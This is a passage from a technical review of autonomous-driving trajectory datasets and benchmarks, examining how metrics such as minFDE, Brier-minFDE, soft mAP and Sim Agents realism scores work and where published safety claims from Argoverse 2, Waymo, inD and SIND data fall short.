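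Changes to the driving software are a likelier explanation for the difference in headways than smoothing. The only clear difference from Phoenix is for robotaxis following human drivers, and in the Waymo data the robotaxi is the ego vehicle. Yao notes that ego vehicles measure their own positions with satellite and motion sensors, and estimates that their tracks contain less noise than those of the vehicles around them. If smoothing were the main cause, the effect should be larger for human-driven cars, which Waymo's software has to track from outside.

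The smoothing may still have affected the braking results. To separate the causes, researchers would need to film the same cars from above while the cars' own sensors recorded the scene. Until then, the study is good evidence that the Waymo data does not represent how robotaxis drove in Phoenix in 2023, but weaker evidence that the data's processing distorts the motion.

### How missing vehicle sizes make encounters look safer

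A position error of 25 centimetres changes the calculated arrival time of a car travelling at 5 m/s by only 0.05 seconds. Omitting the cars' sizes, as the Argoverse 2 forecasting files do, has a much larger effect on post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and the next entering it.

Suppose that two cars, each 4.5 metres long, cross the same point at right angles at 5 m/s. An analyst who measures from centre to centre makes two errors:

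First car: its rear bumper clears the point 2.25 / 5 = 0.45 s after its centre does.

Second car: its front bumper reaches the point 2.25 / 5 = 0.45 s before its centre does.

Total error: 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 s

If two cars 4.5 metres long cross at right angles at 5 metres per second, and their centres pass the crossing point 1.9 seconds apart, the real gap is at most 1.0 second. An analyst who measures between centres and uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds would miss this conflict. The cars' widths reduce the gap further, because their paths overlap over an area of road. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the total error is (4.5 + 1.8) / 5 = 1.26 seconds, and the real gap is only 0.64 seconds.

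The error also grows as cars slow down. Counting only their lengths, it is 0.45 seconds at 10 m/s and 1.8 seconds at 2.5 m/s. A comparison based on centres would therefore make an intersection where cars turn slowly look safer than a faster one with the same real gaps.

Assuming a size for each type of vehicle, as Wilson and colleagues suggest, removes most of the error for ordinary cars. If a pickup is really 5.5 metres long, treating it as a 4.5-metre car leaves a timing error of 0.1 seconds at 5 m/s. The error is larger for trucks because Argoverse 2 has a class for buses but not for trucks. At the same speed, a 10-metre truck with an assumed length of 4.5 metres would appear to clear the conflict area 0.55 seconds too early.

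## What benchmark scores measure and what they cannot test

Most motion-prediction benchmarks let a model predict several paths for a road user, usually six, and score the one closest to the recorded path.

### How the distance measures work

The usual measures are the minimum average displacement error (minADE), the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) and the miss rate. Let y(t) be the recorded position at step t, pₖ(t) the predicted position in guess k, and T the last step. Vertical bars mean straight-line distance.

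minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ |pₖ(t) − y(t)|

minFDE = minₖ |pₖ(T) − y(T)|

Miss = 1 if |pₖ(T) − y(T)| > 2 m for all six guesses, otherwise 0

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom the model's prediction counts as a miss. Wilson and colleagues use all three measures for Argoverse 2, where the last predicted step is six seconds after the prediction is made.

The definitions vary a little between benchmarks. *RESET* (2023), which tests a prediction model on Argoverse 2, takes minADE from the guess with the closest endpoint, while Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page uses the guess with the smallest average error. Waymo also replaces the 2-metre circle with a rectangle aligned with the road user's heading. The rectangle's size depends on the road user's speed at the moment of prediction (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*).

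In this invented example, a car approaches a red light at 10 m/s, with its centre 28 metres from the stop line. The driver brakes and stops after 25 metres, just short of the line. To keep the sums short, the table uses only the positions after 2, 4 and 6 seconds, in metres from the start.

| Path | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 16 | 24 | 25 | – | – |
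| Guess 1: stops at the line | 15 | 23 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Guess 2: stops 5 m further back | 15 | 20 | 20 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Guesses 3 to 5: stop further back still | – | – | – | Over 3.3 | Over 5.0 |
| Guess 6: drives through the red | 20 | 40 | 60 | 18.3 | 35.0 |

The model's minADE and minFDE are both 1.0 metre, and it has no miss.

### A good score with a path through a red light

Guess 6 does not affect any of the three scores. The scores would not change if guesses 2 to 5 also drove through the red light. A planner that received these predictions might brake for a car that was never going to enter the intersection.

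Argoverse 2 ranks entries by Brier-minFDE, which accounts for the model's confidence by adding (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the model gave to the guess that ended closest to the true endpoint. If that guess missed by 1.0 m and had a probability of 0.4, the score would be 1.0 + 0.36 = 1.36. The penalty depends only on p, so the score is the same whether the model gave the other 0.6 to harmless early stops or to running the light.

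Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP (mean average precision), which rewards a model for giving its highest confidence to guesses that end inside the rectangle. Knoche and colleagues describe how the benchmark scores each kind of recorded path separately, such as straight, left turn and stationary, then averages the results so that the many cars going straight don't dominate. But any confident guess outside the rectangle counts as a false positive, whether the predicted move is legal or not.

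The opposite problem arises when a model predicts a reasonable path that the driver did not take. Suppose the light turns yellow at the moment of prediction, and the driver can either stop comfortably or cross the line about 2.6 seconds later, before the four-second yellow ends. If the driver stops and all six predictions have the car continuing, the model gets a miss and a minFDE of about 35 metres. It would get the same scores if its closest prediction ended inside a building 35 metres from where the car stopped.

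Allowing six guesses reduces this problem, because a good model can include both stopping and continuing. But the scores may then overstate how well the model would work for a planner that has to rely on a single prediction. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition, missed 19 percent of the time with six guesses and 60 percent with one.

*Diverse Multiple Trajectory Prediction Using a Two-stage Prediction Network Trained with Lane Loss* (2022) argues that minADE and minFDE cannot show whether predictions are realistic, because they depend only on distance from the recorded path. It proposes minLaneFDE, which measures whether the predictions cover the manoeuvres that the lanes allow. But lane centrelines do not include signal states, so minLaneFDE would also reward a prediction that runs a red light.

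Predictions for several road users can also conflict. In the left turn from the first section, a model might correctly predict in one guess that the cyclist rides on and in another that the car waits. If the two road users are scored separately, both predictions could count as hits, although no single guess describes what happened. The joint version in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* counts a hit only if one guess places everyone in the group close enough to their true positions. It rewards consistency but still compares the group with only one recorded outcome.

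### What the leaderboards show

The Argoverse 2 figures below come from Wilson and colleagues' December 2022 copy of the leaderboard. Knoche and colleagues name a newer model, DONUT, as the state of the art on that dataset in 2026. The Waymo figures are test scores they published in July 2026.

| Benchmark | Entry | minFDE | Miss rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | BANet | 1.36 m | 19% | 1.92 (Brier-minFDE, lower is better) |
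| Waymo | IMPACT, several models combined | 1.13 m | 10.9% | 0.480 (soft mAP, higher is better) |
| Waymo | DONUT-NLL, guesses chosen for coverage | 1.33 m | 9.0% | 0.502 (soft mAP) |
| Waymo | DONUT-NLL, guesses chosen for distance | 1.03 m | 12.0% | 0.165 (soft mAP) |

Scores on the two benchmarks cannot be compared because the benchmarks use different clips, prediction lengths and definitions of a miss. BANet's Brier penalty is 1.92 − 1.36 = 0.56, so it typically gave its most accurate prediction a probability of only about a quarter.

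The last two rows come from the same model, DONUT-NLL, which Knoche and colleagues trained to estimate how likely each possible future is. They then chose six paths from that estimate in two ways. Placing several guesses close together where the road user will most likely end up helps minFDE, while spreading them out helps soft mAP, because a second guess inside the same rectangle does not raise the score. Changing the selection method changed minFDE by 0.30 metres, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the other entries in their table.

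Many models are designed to fit one of these measures. Some update only the closest guess during training, just as minFDE scores only the closest guess. In the example above, this training would leave guess 6's path uncorrected. ModeSeq, another model on the Waymo leaderboard, uses the benchmark's definition of a hit in training. Knoche and colleagues argue that researchers should instead train models on the probability of the recorded paths and choose the six guesses in a separate step. This would make it easier to tell a better forecast from a better fit to the scoring rule.

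Researchers use leaderboard scores mainly to claim that a model is state of the art, sometimes by small margins. DONUT-NLL beat the previous best minFDE in the table by 2 centimetres. Averaging over tens of thousands of road users can reveal a difference that small, but Yao estimates that the typical error in Waymo's recorded vehicle positions is larger, so the gain is weak evidence of safer driving.

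The scores also support claims about efficiency. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Trajectory Mamba*, report that their model needs a quarter of the computation of existing methods and over 40 percent fewer parameters, while beating most earlier models on Argoverse 1 and 2. They also describe a component that processes pedestrians and traffic lights together, because both control when vehicles can move. Neither dataset has signal states, so the scores cannot show whether the model uses traffic lights well.

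### Log replay

A prediction score does not show how a car would drive, so developers also test driving software in simulation. Waymo's *Waymax*, a simulator that runs on the company's motion data, offers log replay, in which other road users do not react to the software's car. It can also keep vehicles on their recorded paths while adjusting their speed with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula based on the gap to the vehicle ahead. These vehicles can brake for the software's car, but they cannot swerve or choose another route.

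In the paper that introduced INTERACTION, Zhan and colleagues consider log replay more suitable when other road users move independently of the tested vehicle. Their examples are a tested vehicle that does not have the right of way and one whose right of way other drivers ignore.

A left turn across oncoming traffic shows why the condition is hard to meet. The turning car normally has to give way, so an oncoming driver should not need to react to it. But in the FLUID recordings, the oncoming vehicle yielded in nearly half of such encounters. When a tester replays one of those, the oncoming car slows down whether the software waits or pushes in, so software that never gives way would pass the test. In most of the other recordings, the turning driver waited. When those are replayed, the same software could drive into an oncoming car whose real driver might have braked.

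Replay works better when the software drives much as the original driver did, because other road users' recorded reactions still fit its behavior. It also works for a car that stops at a red light with nobody behind it. The longer the software drives differently, the less useful the recorded traffic is for testing.

### Simulations with road users who react

The alternative is to control the other road users with behaviour models, which Waymo calls sim agents. Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes a challenge in which entrants receive one second of a recorded scene and must simulate 32 versions of how every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist moves over the next eight seconds. The challenge scores the realism of the simulated traffic. It does not test a particular company's driving software, although entrants must model the automated car separately so that a tester could later substitute new software.

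Each scene has only one recorded future, so the evaluators cannot compare the 32 simulated futures with everything people might have done. For features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurred, they estimate how probable the recorded value is given the 32 simulated ones. The realism score is a weighted average of these probabilities.

The best recent scores differ by less than 0.002. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855 and TrajTok at 0.7852. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for RLFTSim. A model that moves every agent at constant velocity scores 0.3985. The recorded futures of real traffic score only 0.8330 under this method, less than 0.05 above the best models.

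A higher score does not always mean better driving. Cornelisse notes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score's weight, and that both are scored as yes or no. In a test on recordings without such events, adding one collision to each of the 32 simulated futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single future barely changed it.

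A second problem is that errors in the data affect the scores. In 5,000 random training scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2 percent of the recorded tracks and off-road events in 16.3 percent. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, because the dataset shows ordinary driving. Lu and colleagues independently put the logged off-road rate at about 17 percent. To test the effect, Cornelisse compared exact copies of the recorded paths with copies in which all collision and off-road flags had been removed. The copies without flags scored 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

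A similar conflict appears in later models. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, with models that learned largely by practising against copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-taught model, but it collided more often and completed its task less often.

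### Red lights in the simulation scores

Waymo added a red-light measure to the Sim Agents score in 2025. It checks whether a vehicle passed a red light and leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. In SIND, riders of two- and three-wheelers ran red lights far more often than drivers did, so a simulator could get their behaviour at lights badly wrong without affecting this measure.

The challenge uses the same clips as Waymo's prediction benchmark, so the red-light check presumably depends on the signal states in those files. Most of these states are missing or unknown, and the check cannot count a car as running a light whose state was not recorded. It therefore works mainly for traffic on the recording car's own approach. Yan, Liang and colleagues did not repair the test clips, so their labels cannot supply the missing states for leaderboard scoring.

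The measure also has little weight. Waymo's configuration file sets the weights, but the scores that Lu and colleagues list for groups of features are enough to work out the approximate shares. Weights of 20 percent for motion, 45 percent for interactions and 35 percent for the map reproduce the totals. For SMART-R1:

0.20 × 0.4940 + 0.45 × 0.8109 + 0.35 × 0.9194 = 0.7855

According to Cornelisse, leaving the road accounts for 25 percent of the total. If that still holds, the red-light measure and the distance to the road edge split the map group's remaining 10 percent.

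For one car that stopped at a red light in the recording, the red-light measure might work like this:

| Simulated futures in which the car runs the red | Probability of the recorded stop | Largest possible loss in the car's total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 of 32 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

This calculation assumes that the measure counts a violation as a yes-or-no event in each future, as the collision measure does. A car that runs the light in one future out of 32 would then barely lower the score. A simulator that made every car do this would produce several times as many violations as SIND, where about 0.6 percent of motor vehicles ran the red.

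If the data shows a red light when the real light was green, the recorded car appears to run the red light, and a simulated car scores better by doing the same. Yan, Liang and colleagues found that such apparent violations are common in the original clips.

Comparisons with older entries also need care. *RLFTSim* (2026) recalculates earlier results with the 2025 weights and assumes a perfect red-light value of 1, because earlier versions of the challenge did not measure it. If a model's real value were 0.9, its total could be up to 0.01 too high, while the four leading scores above differ by only 0.0013.

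Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, checked all moving road users in simulations built on the Waymo data and found at least one traffic-rule violation in 33 to 39 percent of scenes, depending on the simulator. Replaying the recordings gave 20.7 percent. Wrong labels probably account for many of the violations in the replays, so 20.7 percent is a better baseline for the simulators than zero.

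They attribute some of the simulators' abnormal behaviour to what the recording car could not see. If a driver brakes for an obstacle outside the sensors' view, the recording shows a car stopping for no visible reason, and a model trained on it may learn to do the same. Their remedy, CRAFT, is a second model that scores each possible next move and steers the simulator away from collisions, off-road driving and violations. Applied to a simulator called CAT-K, it reduced the share of scenes with a violation from 36.5 to 26.6 percent. The realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.719, so a developer who chose a simulator by that score alone would pick the version with more violations.

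A red-light score also needs a companion measure of whether vehicles get through the intersection, because a car that never moves never runs a red light. Lu and colleagues met a similar problem while training simulated road users that a tester can adjust to drive more cautiously or more slowly. In an early version, 76 percent of the adjusted road users stalled, which made them appear to respond very strongly to the speed setting.

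nuPlan tests driving software itself, with a set of scores for the planned path. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares its categories with Waymo's and names comfort, collisions and time to collision, and staying on the drivable area. It does not name a category for traffic lights. *AutoWorld* also uses nuPlan data and reports collisions and off-road driving, both much lower than the next-best method, but these figures say nothing about red lights.

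A developer could add a red-light score to nuPlan, but the score would be limited because the dataset's traffic-light colours are inferred. If the original driver ran a red light, the file may show green, and a car that correctly stopped there would appear to have stopped for no reason.

### Which questions the datasets can test

Different tests of driving software at an intersection require different information from a dataset. The tracks in all the trajectory datasets begin after other software has detected the road users, so researchers can use them to test whether a car plans well around a pedestrian it knows about, but not whether its cameras would have noticed the pedestrian.

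Stopping at a red light is the easiest behaviour to test. The tester needs the position of the stop line and a signal record that does not depend on the traffic. Log replay is often good enough, since the decision to stop rarely depends on how others respond. Drone recordings also let the software take the place of any car that approached the light.

Testing whether driving software yields to a cyclist requires a dataset that labels cyclists as a separate class, records their size and, at signalised intersections, includes the signal states for both the vehicle's and the cyclist's movements. Replaying the recorded trajectories can show whether the software waits. If it turns in front of the cyclist instead, the tester needs a simulated cyclist that can brake or swerve to find out how serious the mistake was.

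To test how driving software handles a hidden pedestrian, a tester needs to know that the pedestrian was there and when the software's sensors could first have detected them. A drone recording shows that the pedestrian was there, and the tester can estimate the detection time by drawing lines of sight past the recorded vehicles. Data on buildings and trees that block the view must come from another source. The Sim Agents challenge cannot run this test because it leaves out any road user who appears after the simulation starts.

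A night test needs the time of each recording and many encounters in the dark. It would show whether road users behave differently at night and whether the software accounts for this. Testing whether the car can detect people in the dark requires datasets with camera images or laser scans.

The table adds a test for reacting to another driver who runs a red light.

| Test question | Data needed | Datasets that supply it | Datasets that supply part of it |
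|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop at red? | Independent signal states, stop lines | SIND, SinD 2.0, FLUID (to the nearest second), DLR Urban Traffic, INT2 | Waymo and Lyft (lights the car's cameras saw), nuPlan (inferred colours) |
| Does it yield to a cyclist when turning? | Separate cyclist class, sizes, signal states where there are lights | SIND, SinD 2.0 | DLR Urban Traffic (most left turns there have their own arrow), inD (no cyclist sizes), Waymo (few signal states), Argoverse 2 (no sizes or signal states) |
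| Does it cope with a hidden pedestrian? | Everyone present, and what the tested car could see | None | SinD 2.0 (labels blocked lines of sight), Waymo (marks moments without a measurement) |
| Does it work at night? | Recording times, many encounters in the dark | None | DLR Urban Traffic (parts of two nights, few pedestrians), Waymo and Argoverse 2 (night clips likely but not labelled) |
| Does it react to a driver who runs a red? | Real violations, independent signal states | SIND (29 cars) | SinD 2.0 (labels not yet checked on a large scale), Waymo (real violations mixed with wrong labels) |

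## Published safety claims that rest on these datasets

Safety researchers also use trajectory datasets to make claims about real traffic, such as how people behave around automated vehicles. Like tests of driving software, these claims can fail because the dataset lacks a field they depend on.

Crash-rate comparisons use data other than the public trajectory datasets. They compare a fleet's crash rate over millions of miles with that of human drivers. For example, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reported 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crash rates do not measure how other drivers react to the fleet's cars or how close the near misses were. By the rule of three, the public trajectory datasets are too small to give a useful crash rate, so the five claims below rely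 on gaps, headways and violations instead.

### Intersection conflicts with and without an automated vehicle

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2*, concluded that automated vehicles do not raise the risk for human drivers or pedestrians at intersections, but do slow traffic, especially in unprotected left turns. They chose Argoverse 2 over five other fleet datasets because it identifies the automated vehicle, contains varied conflicts and has tracks long enough to follow a conflict from start to finish.

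They selected cases that met four conditions:

- The paths of two road users cross, or two vehicles from non-adjacent lanes enter the same lane.
- The two pass the conflict point less than 5 seconds apart, or their centres come within 8 metres of each other.
- At least one of them speeds up or brakes at more than 1 m/s² before reaching that point.
- Nobody else passes through the conflict area before them in the clip.

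This produced 5,851 cases with an automated vehicle and 16,377 without one. Positions near the start and end of each clip implied sudden drops in speed that the recorded speeds did not show, so the team rebuilt the positions from the recorded speeds. For human-driven vehicles, this cut the average difference between implied and recorded speed from 3.30 to 0.30 m/s.

To measure safety, Li and colleagues compared post-encroachment times and how hard the second vehicle braked. To measure efficiency, they calculated the shortest interval at which the same encounter could repeat at the same spot without one pair of vehicles delaying the next, and converted it into a flow of vehicles per hour. The table shows their averages for left turns across oncoming traffic:

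| | Human drivers only | Automated vehicle goes first | Automated vehicle goes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | 3.25 s | 3.17 s | 4.15 s |
| Possible flow per lane | 675 an hour | 651 an hour | 563 an hour |

Human drivers who went second braked similarly and left about the same gap whether the first vehicle was automated or human-driven. Automated vehicles that went second braked earlier and more gently and left a longer gap, which accounts for most of the lost traffic flow. Pedestrians left an average of 3.88 seconds when crossing after an automated vehicle, compared with 3.42 after a human-driven one. Li and colleagues interpret the longer gap as caution by some pedestrians.

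The claim requires accurate paths and speeds, a label for the automated vehicle, the size of each road user and a way to tell which intersections have traffic lights. Argoverse 2 supplies the first two. Because it has no vehicle sizes, Li and colleagues based their timings on the centres of the road users.

It also has no field for traffic control. The page for the resulting dataset, *A Comparative Conflict Resolution Dataset Derived from Argoverse-2* (2024), describes the intersections as unsignalised, but the published selection steps do not check for traffic lights. Some of the intersections probably are signalised, because a driver who turns left on a circular green across oncoming traffic can meet all four conditions.

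Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to Argoverse 2 and the measures they chose. They checked that the groups had similar speeds and passing directions, but they call this check rough and say short tracks may bias the results.

The missing sizes could shrink the difference between automated and human drivers who go second. Timing the centre of a car 4.5 metres long delays its apparent arrival by:

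Human driver crossing at 5 m/s: 2.25 / 5 = 0.45 s

Automated vehicle crossing at 2.5 m/s: 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.90 s

If automated vehicles crossed at half the speed, the missing lengths would account for 0.45 seconds of the 0.90-second difference between the two groups. The missing lengths would account for the whole difference only if automated vehicles crossed at about 1.7 m/s, little more than walking pace. Automated vehicles therefore probably did wait longer than human drivers, although the true difference may be smaller than 0.90 seconds.

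The effect of the missing signal states is harder to assess. An automated vehicle waiting at a red light records left turns on the cross street, which can only enter the human-only group. That group may therefore contain more signalised intersections, and the other group more stop signs, where drivers start from a standstill. Differences between intersections could then explain part of the lost flow. The speed check does not rule this out, because it covers only the vehicle that went first. Researchers can partly exclude signalised sites in datasets that record some of the lights, such as the Waymo and Lyft data. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used these data for a similar comparison.

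The safety conclusion is weaker than the efficiency one. The third selection condition excludes any near miss in which neither road user reacted, and the statistical test for vehicles covered only gaps below 4 seconds. Where vehicles crossed at right angles, human drivers left an average of 3.87 seconds behind an automated vehicle and 3.45 seconds behind another human driver, but the test found no significant difference. This suggests that drivers left similar short gaps in both cases, but it doesn't show that their risk was the same.

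### Headways behind automated vehicles

Several research teams have claimed that people change their behaviour around automated vehicles, following them more closely than they follow human-driven ones. Li and colleagues summarise two studies of the same Waymo car-following data that reached different conclusions. Wen and colleagues (2022) found shorter headways behind automated vehicles, but also steadier driving and longer times to collision, and argued that the risk of a rear-end crash was lower. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, found no significant differences except that drivers stopped closer behind automated vehicles in a queue.

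The data contain 274 cases of a human driver following an automated vehicle and 1,032 of a human driver following a human-driven one. The basic method is to compare the two groups. To show that drivers changed their behaviour, a study also needs data on traffic density and on how the vehicle in front was driven. Ideally, the data would include the same driver behind both kinds of vehicle.

The Waymo files contain positions, speeds and vehicle sizes, and an analyst can estimate traffic density from the surrounding vehicles the sensors detected. The files do not identify drivers, so nobody can follow one person from an automated vehicle to a human-driven one. They also do not record whether the Waymo car was driving itself.

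Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, examined other explanations for the shorter headways. They argue that differences in traffic conditions, in how much people vary their driving and in how the vehicle in front behaves can all shorten the average headway without any change in behaviour. Suppose that every driver keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds in dense traffic and 2.5 seconds in light traffic, whatever vehicle is ahead. If 60 percent of the cases behind automated vehicles come from dense traffic, but only 30 percent of those behind human drivers do, the averages are:

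Behind automated vehicles: 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.9 s

Behind human drivers: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.2 s

Drivers appear to follow automated vehicles 0.3 seconds more closely than human-driven ones, although no driver treats the two differently. The mix can also hide a real change. In dense traffic, a recording car captures many pairs of human drivers but has at most one vehicle directly behind it, so the human pairs may come disproportionately from dense traffic.

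The way the automated vehicle drives is another possible cause. If it brakes early and gently, a driver can follow it more closely with no extra risk, and might do the same behind a person who drove that way. In that case, the driver would be responding to smooth driving rather than to automation.

A driving simulator avoids some of these problems because the experimenter controls the traffic and can observe the same people repeatedly. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that as the share of automated trucks rose, the proportion of time drivers spent following at short gaps fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent. But drivers in this simulator kept longer gaps behind trucks anyway, and they had a truck in front of them more often, so the drop doesn't show that they became more cautious. Differences between drivers were also larger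 than every effect of the experiment. The result concerns motorways, but the mix of vehicles that drivers follow can change in the same way in recorded traffic.

The measured headways may well be right, but the reported change in drivers' behaviour could disappear when comparable cases are compared. It is also unclear how well Waymo's recordings represent newer robotaxis, since the Phoenix comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that the recordings under-represent short headways.

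### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

A cut-in is a lane change into the space ahead of another vehicle. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) claim that people accept smaller gaps when they cut in front of a Waymo car than in front of another human driver. They recommend that automated vehicles on highways allow at least 2 metres of extra space.

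The study used 25,906 scenarios from the Waymo motion dataset in which the Waymo car travelled at 5 m/s or more for at least five seconds. Software searched for cut-ins using eight rules on speed, position, distance and duration. The comparison group was cut-ins in front of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of the Waymo car.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
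| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |
| Median speed difference | 6.90 km/h | 3.83 km/h |

The median gap was about 2 metres smaller in front of Waymo's cars. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

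Supporting the claim requires the positions, sizes and speeds of both vehicles, all of which Waymo supplies. It also requires separating lane changes from other movements and establishing that the Waymo car was driving itself, but the files have no label for automated driving. The missing label matters less if people react to the car's appearance, and more if they exploit its cautious driving, one of the explanations Alhuraish and colleagues propose.

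The team acknowledges that it could not observe drivers' intentions, that traffic density may differ between the groups, and that its data come from a few American cities. It also notes that Waymo's cars leave more space ahead of them, which may itself make these cut-ins possible.

A more serious problem is that Alhuraish and colleagues interpret their speed figures inconsistently. They define the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus that of the vehicle behind it, so a median of +6.90 km/h means that the car cutting in was usually faster than the Waymo car and pulling away. That fits their finding that 91.4 percent of these cut-ins had no time to collision, since vehicles moving apart will not collide. Yet they also describe the difference as a higher closing speed and treat it as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to make room. Elsewhere, they explain the missing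 times to collision by saying that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the car cutting in, which would make the difference zero or negative.

If the definition is right, the gap grows by 1.9 metres per second at constant speeds. A 7.58-metre gap would reach 9.5 metres after one second, almost the same as the median starting gap in front of human drivers. The smaller gaps would then be much less dangerous than the paper suggests.

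The distances also conflict. The lane change begins when the car enters the lane, so the smallest distance during the lane change cannot be larger than the gap at that moment. But the median smallest distance is 4.5 metres larger than the median gap in front of Waymo's cars. The difference is about one car length, so the team may have measured one distance between bumpers and the other between centres.

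Two features of the Waymo data could weaken the result further. The speed filter of 5 m/s (18 km/h) does not exclude city streets, so a car turning out of a side street into the lane ahead might be counted as a cut-in. If the analysis included several of the dataset's overlapping windows from the same segment, it would also have counted some cut-ins more than once and made the p-values too small.

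The 2-metre difference may be real, but it does not show that drivers take greater risks in front of Waymo's cars. By the strictest measure, gaps below 5 metres, the risk was lower in front of Waymo's cars. Recalculating both distances and the speed difference with one definition would settle most of these questions.

### Near misses counted in inD

Li and colleagues used inD in a comparison of near misses and found 1,573 safety-critical events in its ten hours of video. They claim that their own dataset, SinD 2.0, contains many more dangerous encounters than most earlier drone datasets.

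The software that applies the 3-second rule described earlier excludes stationary vehicles, vehicles driving side by side without interacting, and ordinary car-following. Time to collision becomes unreliable when two road users move at nearly the same speed, so the software also filters out noise from small speed differences.

The claim requires accurate positions and the size of everyone involved. inD supplies positions and vehicle sizes but no sizes for cyclists. The claim does not require signal states, and inD has no signals. Comparing places also requires the traffic volume at each, which an analyst can measure by the number of tracks.

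Li and colleagues call the comparison approximate because the datasets differ in viewpoint, in the road users they cover and in the labels they provide. They do not break the result down by amount of traffic, but their figures and inD's published track count allow three different comparisons:

| | inD | SinD 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events per hour | 160 | 1,453 | 9.1 |
| Critical events per 1,000 tracks | 116 | 617 | 5.3 |
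| Share of interactions that were critical | 16.6% | 39.8% | 2.4 |

SinD 2.0 has more critical encounters by every measure, so the claim is right in direction, but much of the ninefold difference reflects busier sites. The first row is useful to a developer who wants many test cases from a few hours of video, and the last row is better for judging how dangerous a typical encounter was.

The missing cyclist sizes probably change the result only slightly, because the 0.18-second error in the earlier left-turn example is small compared with a 3-second threshold. Treating cyclists as points would make some encounters in inD look safer than they were, which would make the difference between the datasets look larger.

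The false collisions that Glasmacher and colleagues found in inD would hardly change a count of 1,573 events. *HERMES* cites a 2026 comparison of post-encroachment times and times to collision computed from automatically extracted tracks. Post-encroachment times were generally more reliable, but neither measure matched values from accurate reference tracks.

The name "safety-critical event" also suggests more danger than the 3-second threshold can establish. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) distinguishes interactions, which are ordinary encounters, from conflicts, in which road users approach a collision, and near misses, which are conflicts serious enough for a safety review. It argues that many datasets can be used to study interactions, but far fewer support credible labels for near misses. inD can show that encounters below the threshold were less common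 in Aachen than at the Chinese sites, but not how many nearly ended in a crash.

The comparison with datasets recorded from vehicles is weaker still. Li and colleagues list about 145,000 critical events in the Waymo data, at a rate of 1,320 an hour. Those figures imply 110 hours of data, but the dataset has 574, so the rate must come from part of the data or from a different measure of time. The figures for Argoverse 2 also imply only 76 hours, but that dataset has 763.

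Makers of other drone datasets have made similar claims. *UAV-Based Road Feature Database Construction for Traffic Engineering* notes that CitySim has markedly more safety-critical events than comparable video datasets, as measured by time to collision and post-encroachment time. CitySim has 19 hours of video from 12 locations, including motorway sections where vehicles merge and weave. Its figures would also have to be adjusted for traffic volume and type before they could show that one intersection was more dangerous than another.

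### Red-light running in SIND

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claim in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* that software can detect traffic violations as they happen. They tested it on recordings of human drivers and found that 545 of 12,994 vehicles (4.19 percent) ran a red light and 101 of 5,467 (1.85 percent) violated another driver's right of way.

The intersection data are an extended version of SIND, with 957 minutes of video and 30,953 tracks from four two-phase intersections in Changchun, Tianjin, Xi'an and Chongqing. For red lights, the software compares each vehicle's position at the stop line with the colour of its light. The right-of-way rule is harder to automate because Chinese law requires only that turning vehicles not interfere with those going straight.

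Yu and colleagues set a numerical threshold for this rule using 554 encounters in which a left-turning and a straight-going vehicle passed the same point less than 5 seconds apart. In 341 of these, the left-turning vehicle went first. The researchers counted the other driver as affected if that driver braked harder than 0.7 m/s² or no longer had a safe stopping distance. They chose a threshold of 3.4 seconds between the two arrival times, which produced 9 false alarms and 42 missed cases.

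A red-light count needs the position of the stop line, accurate vehicle positions and sizes, each vehicle's direction of travel and a signal record that does not depend on the traffic. SIND has all of these. The right-of-way count also needs reliable acceleration data, and SIND's accelerations are calculated from smoothed positions.

In SIND's official repository, Xu and colleagues describe the dataset's violation label as simple and refer to their team's separate method for detecting more kinds of violation. Yu and colleagues say they preferred missed violations to false accusations because regulators might use the software to penalise drivers.

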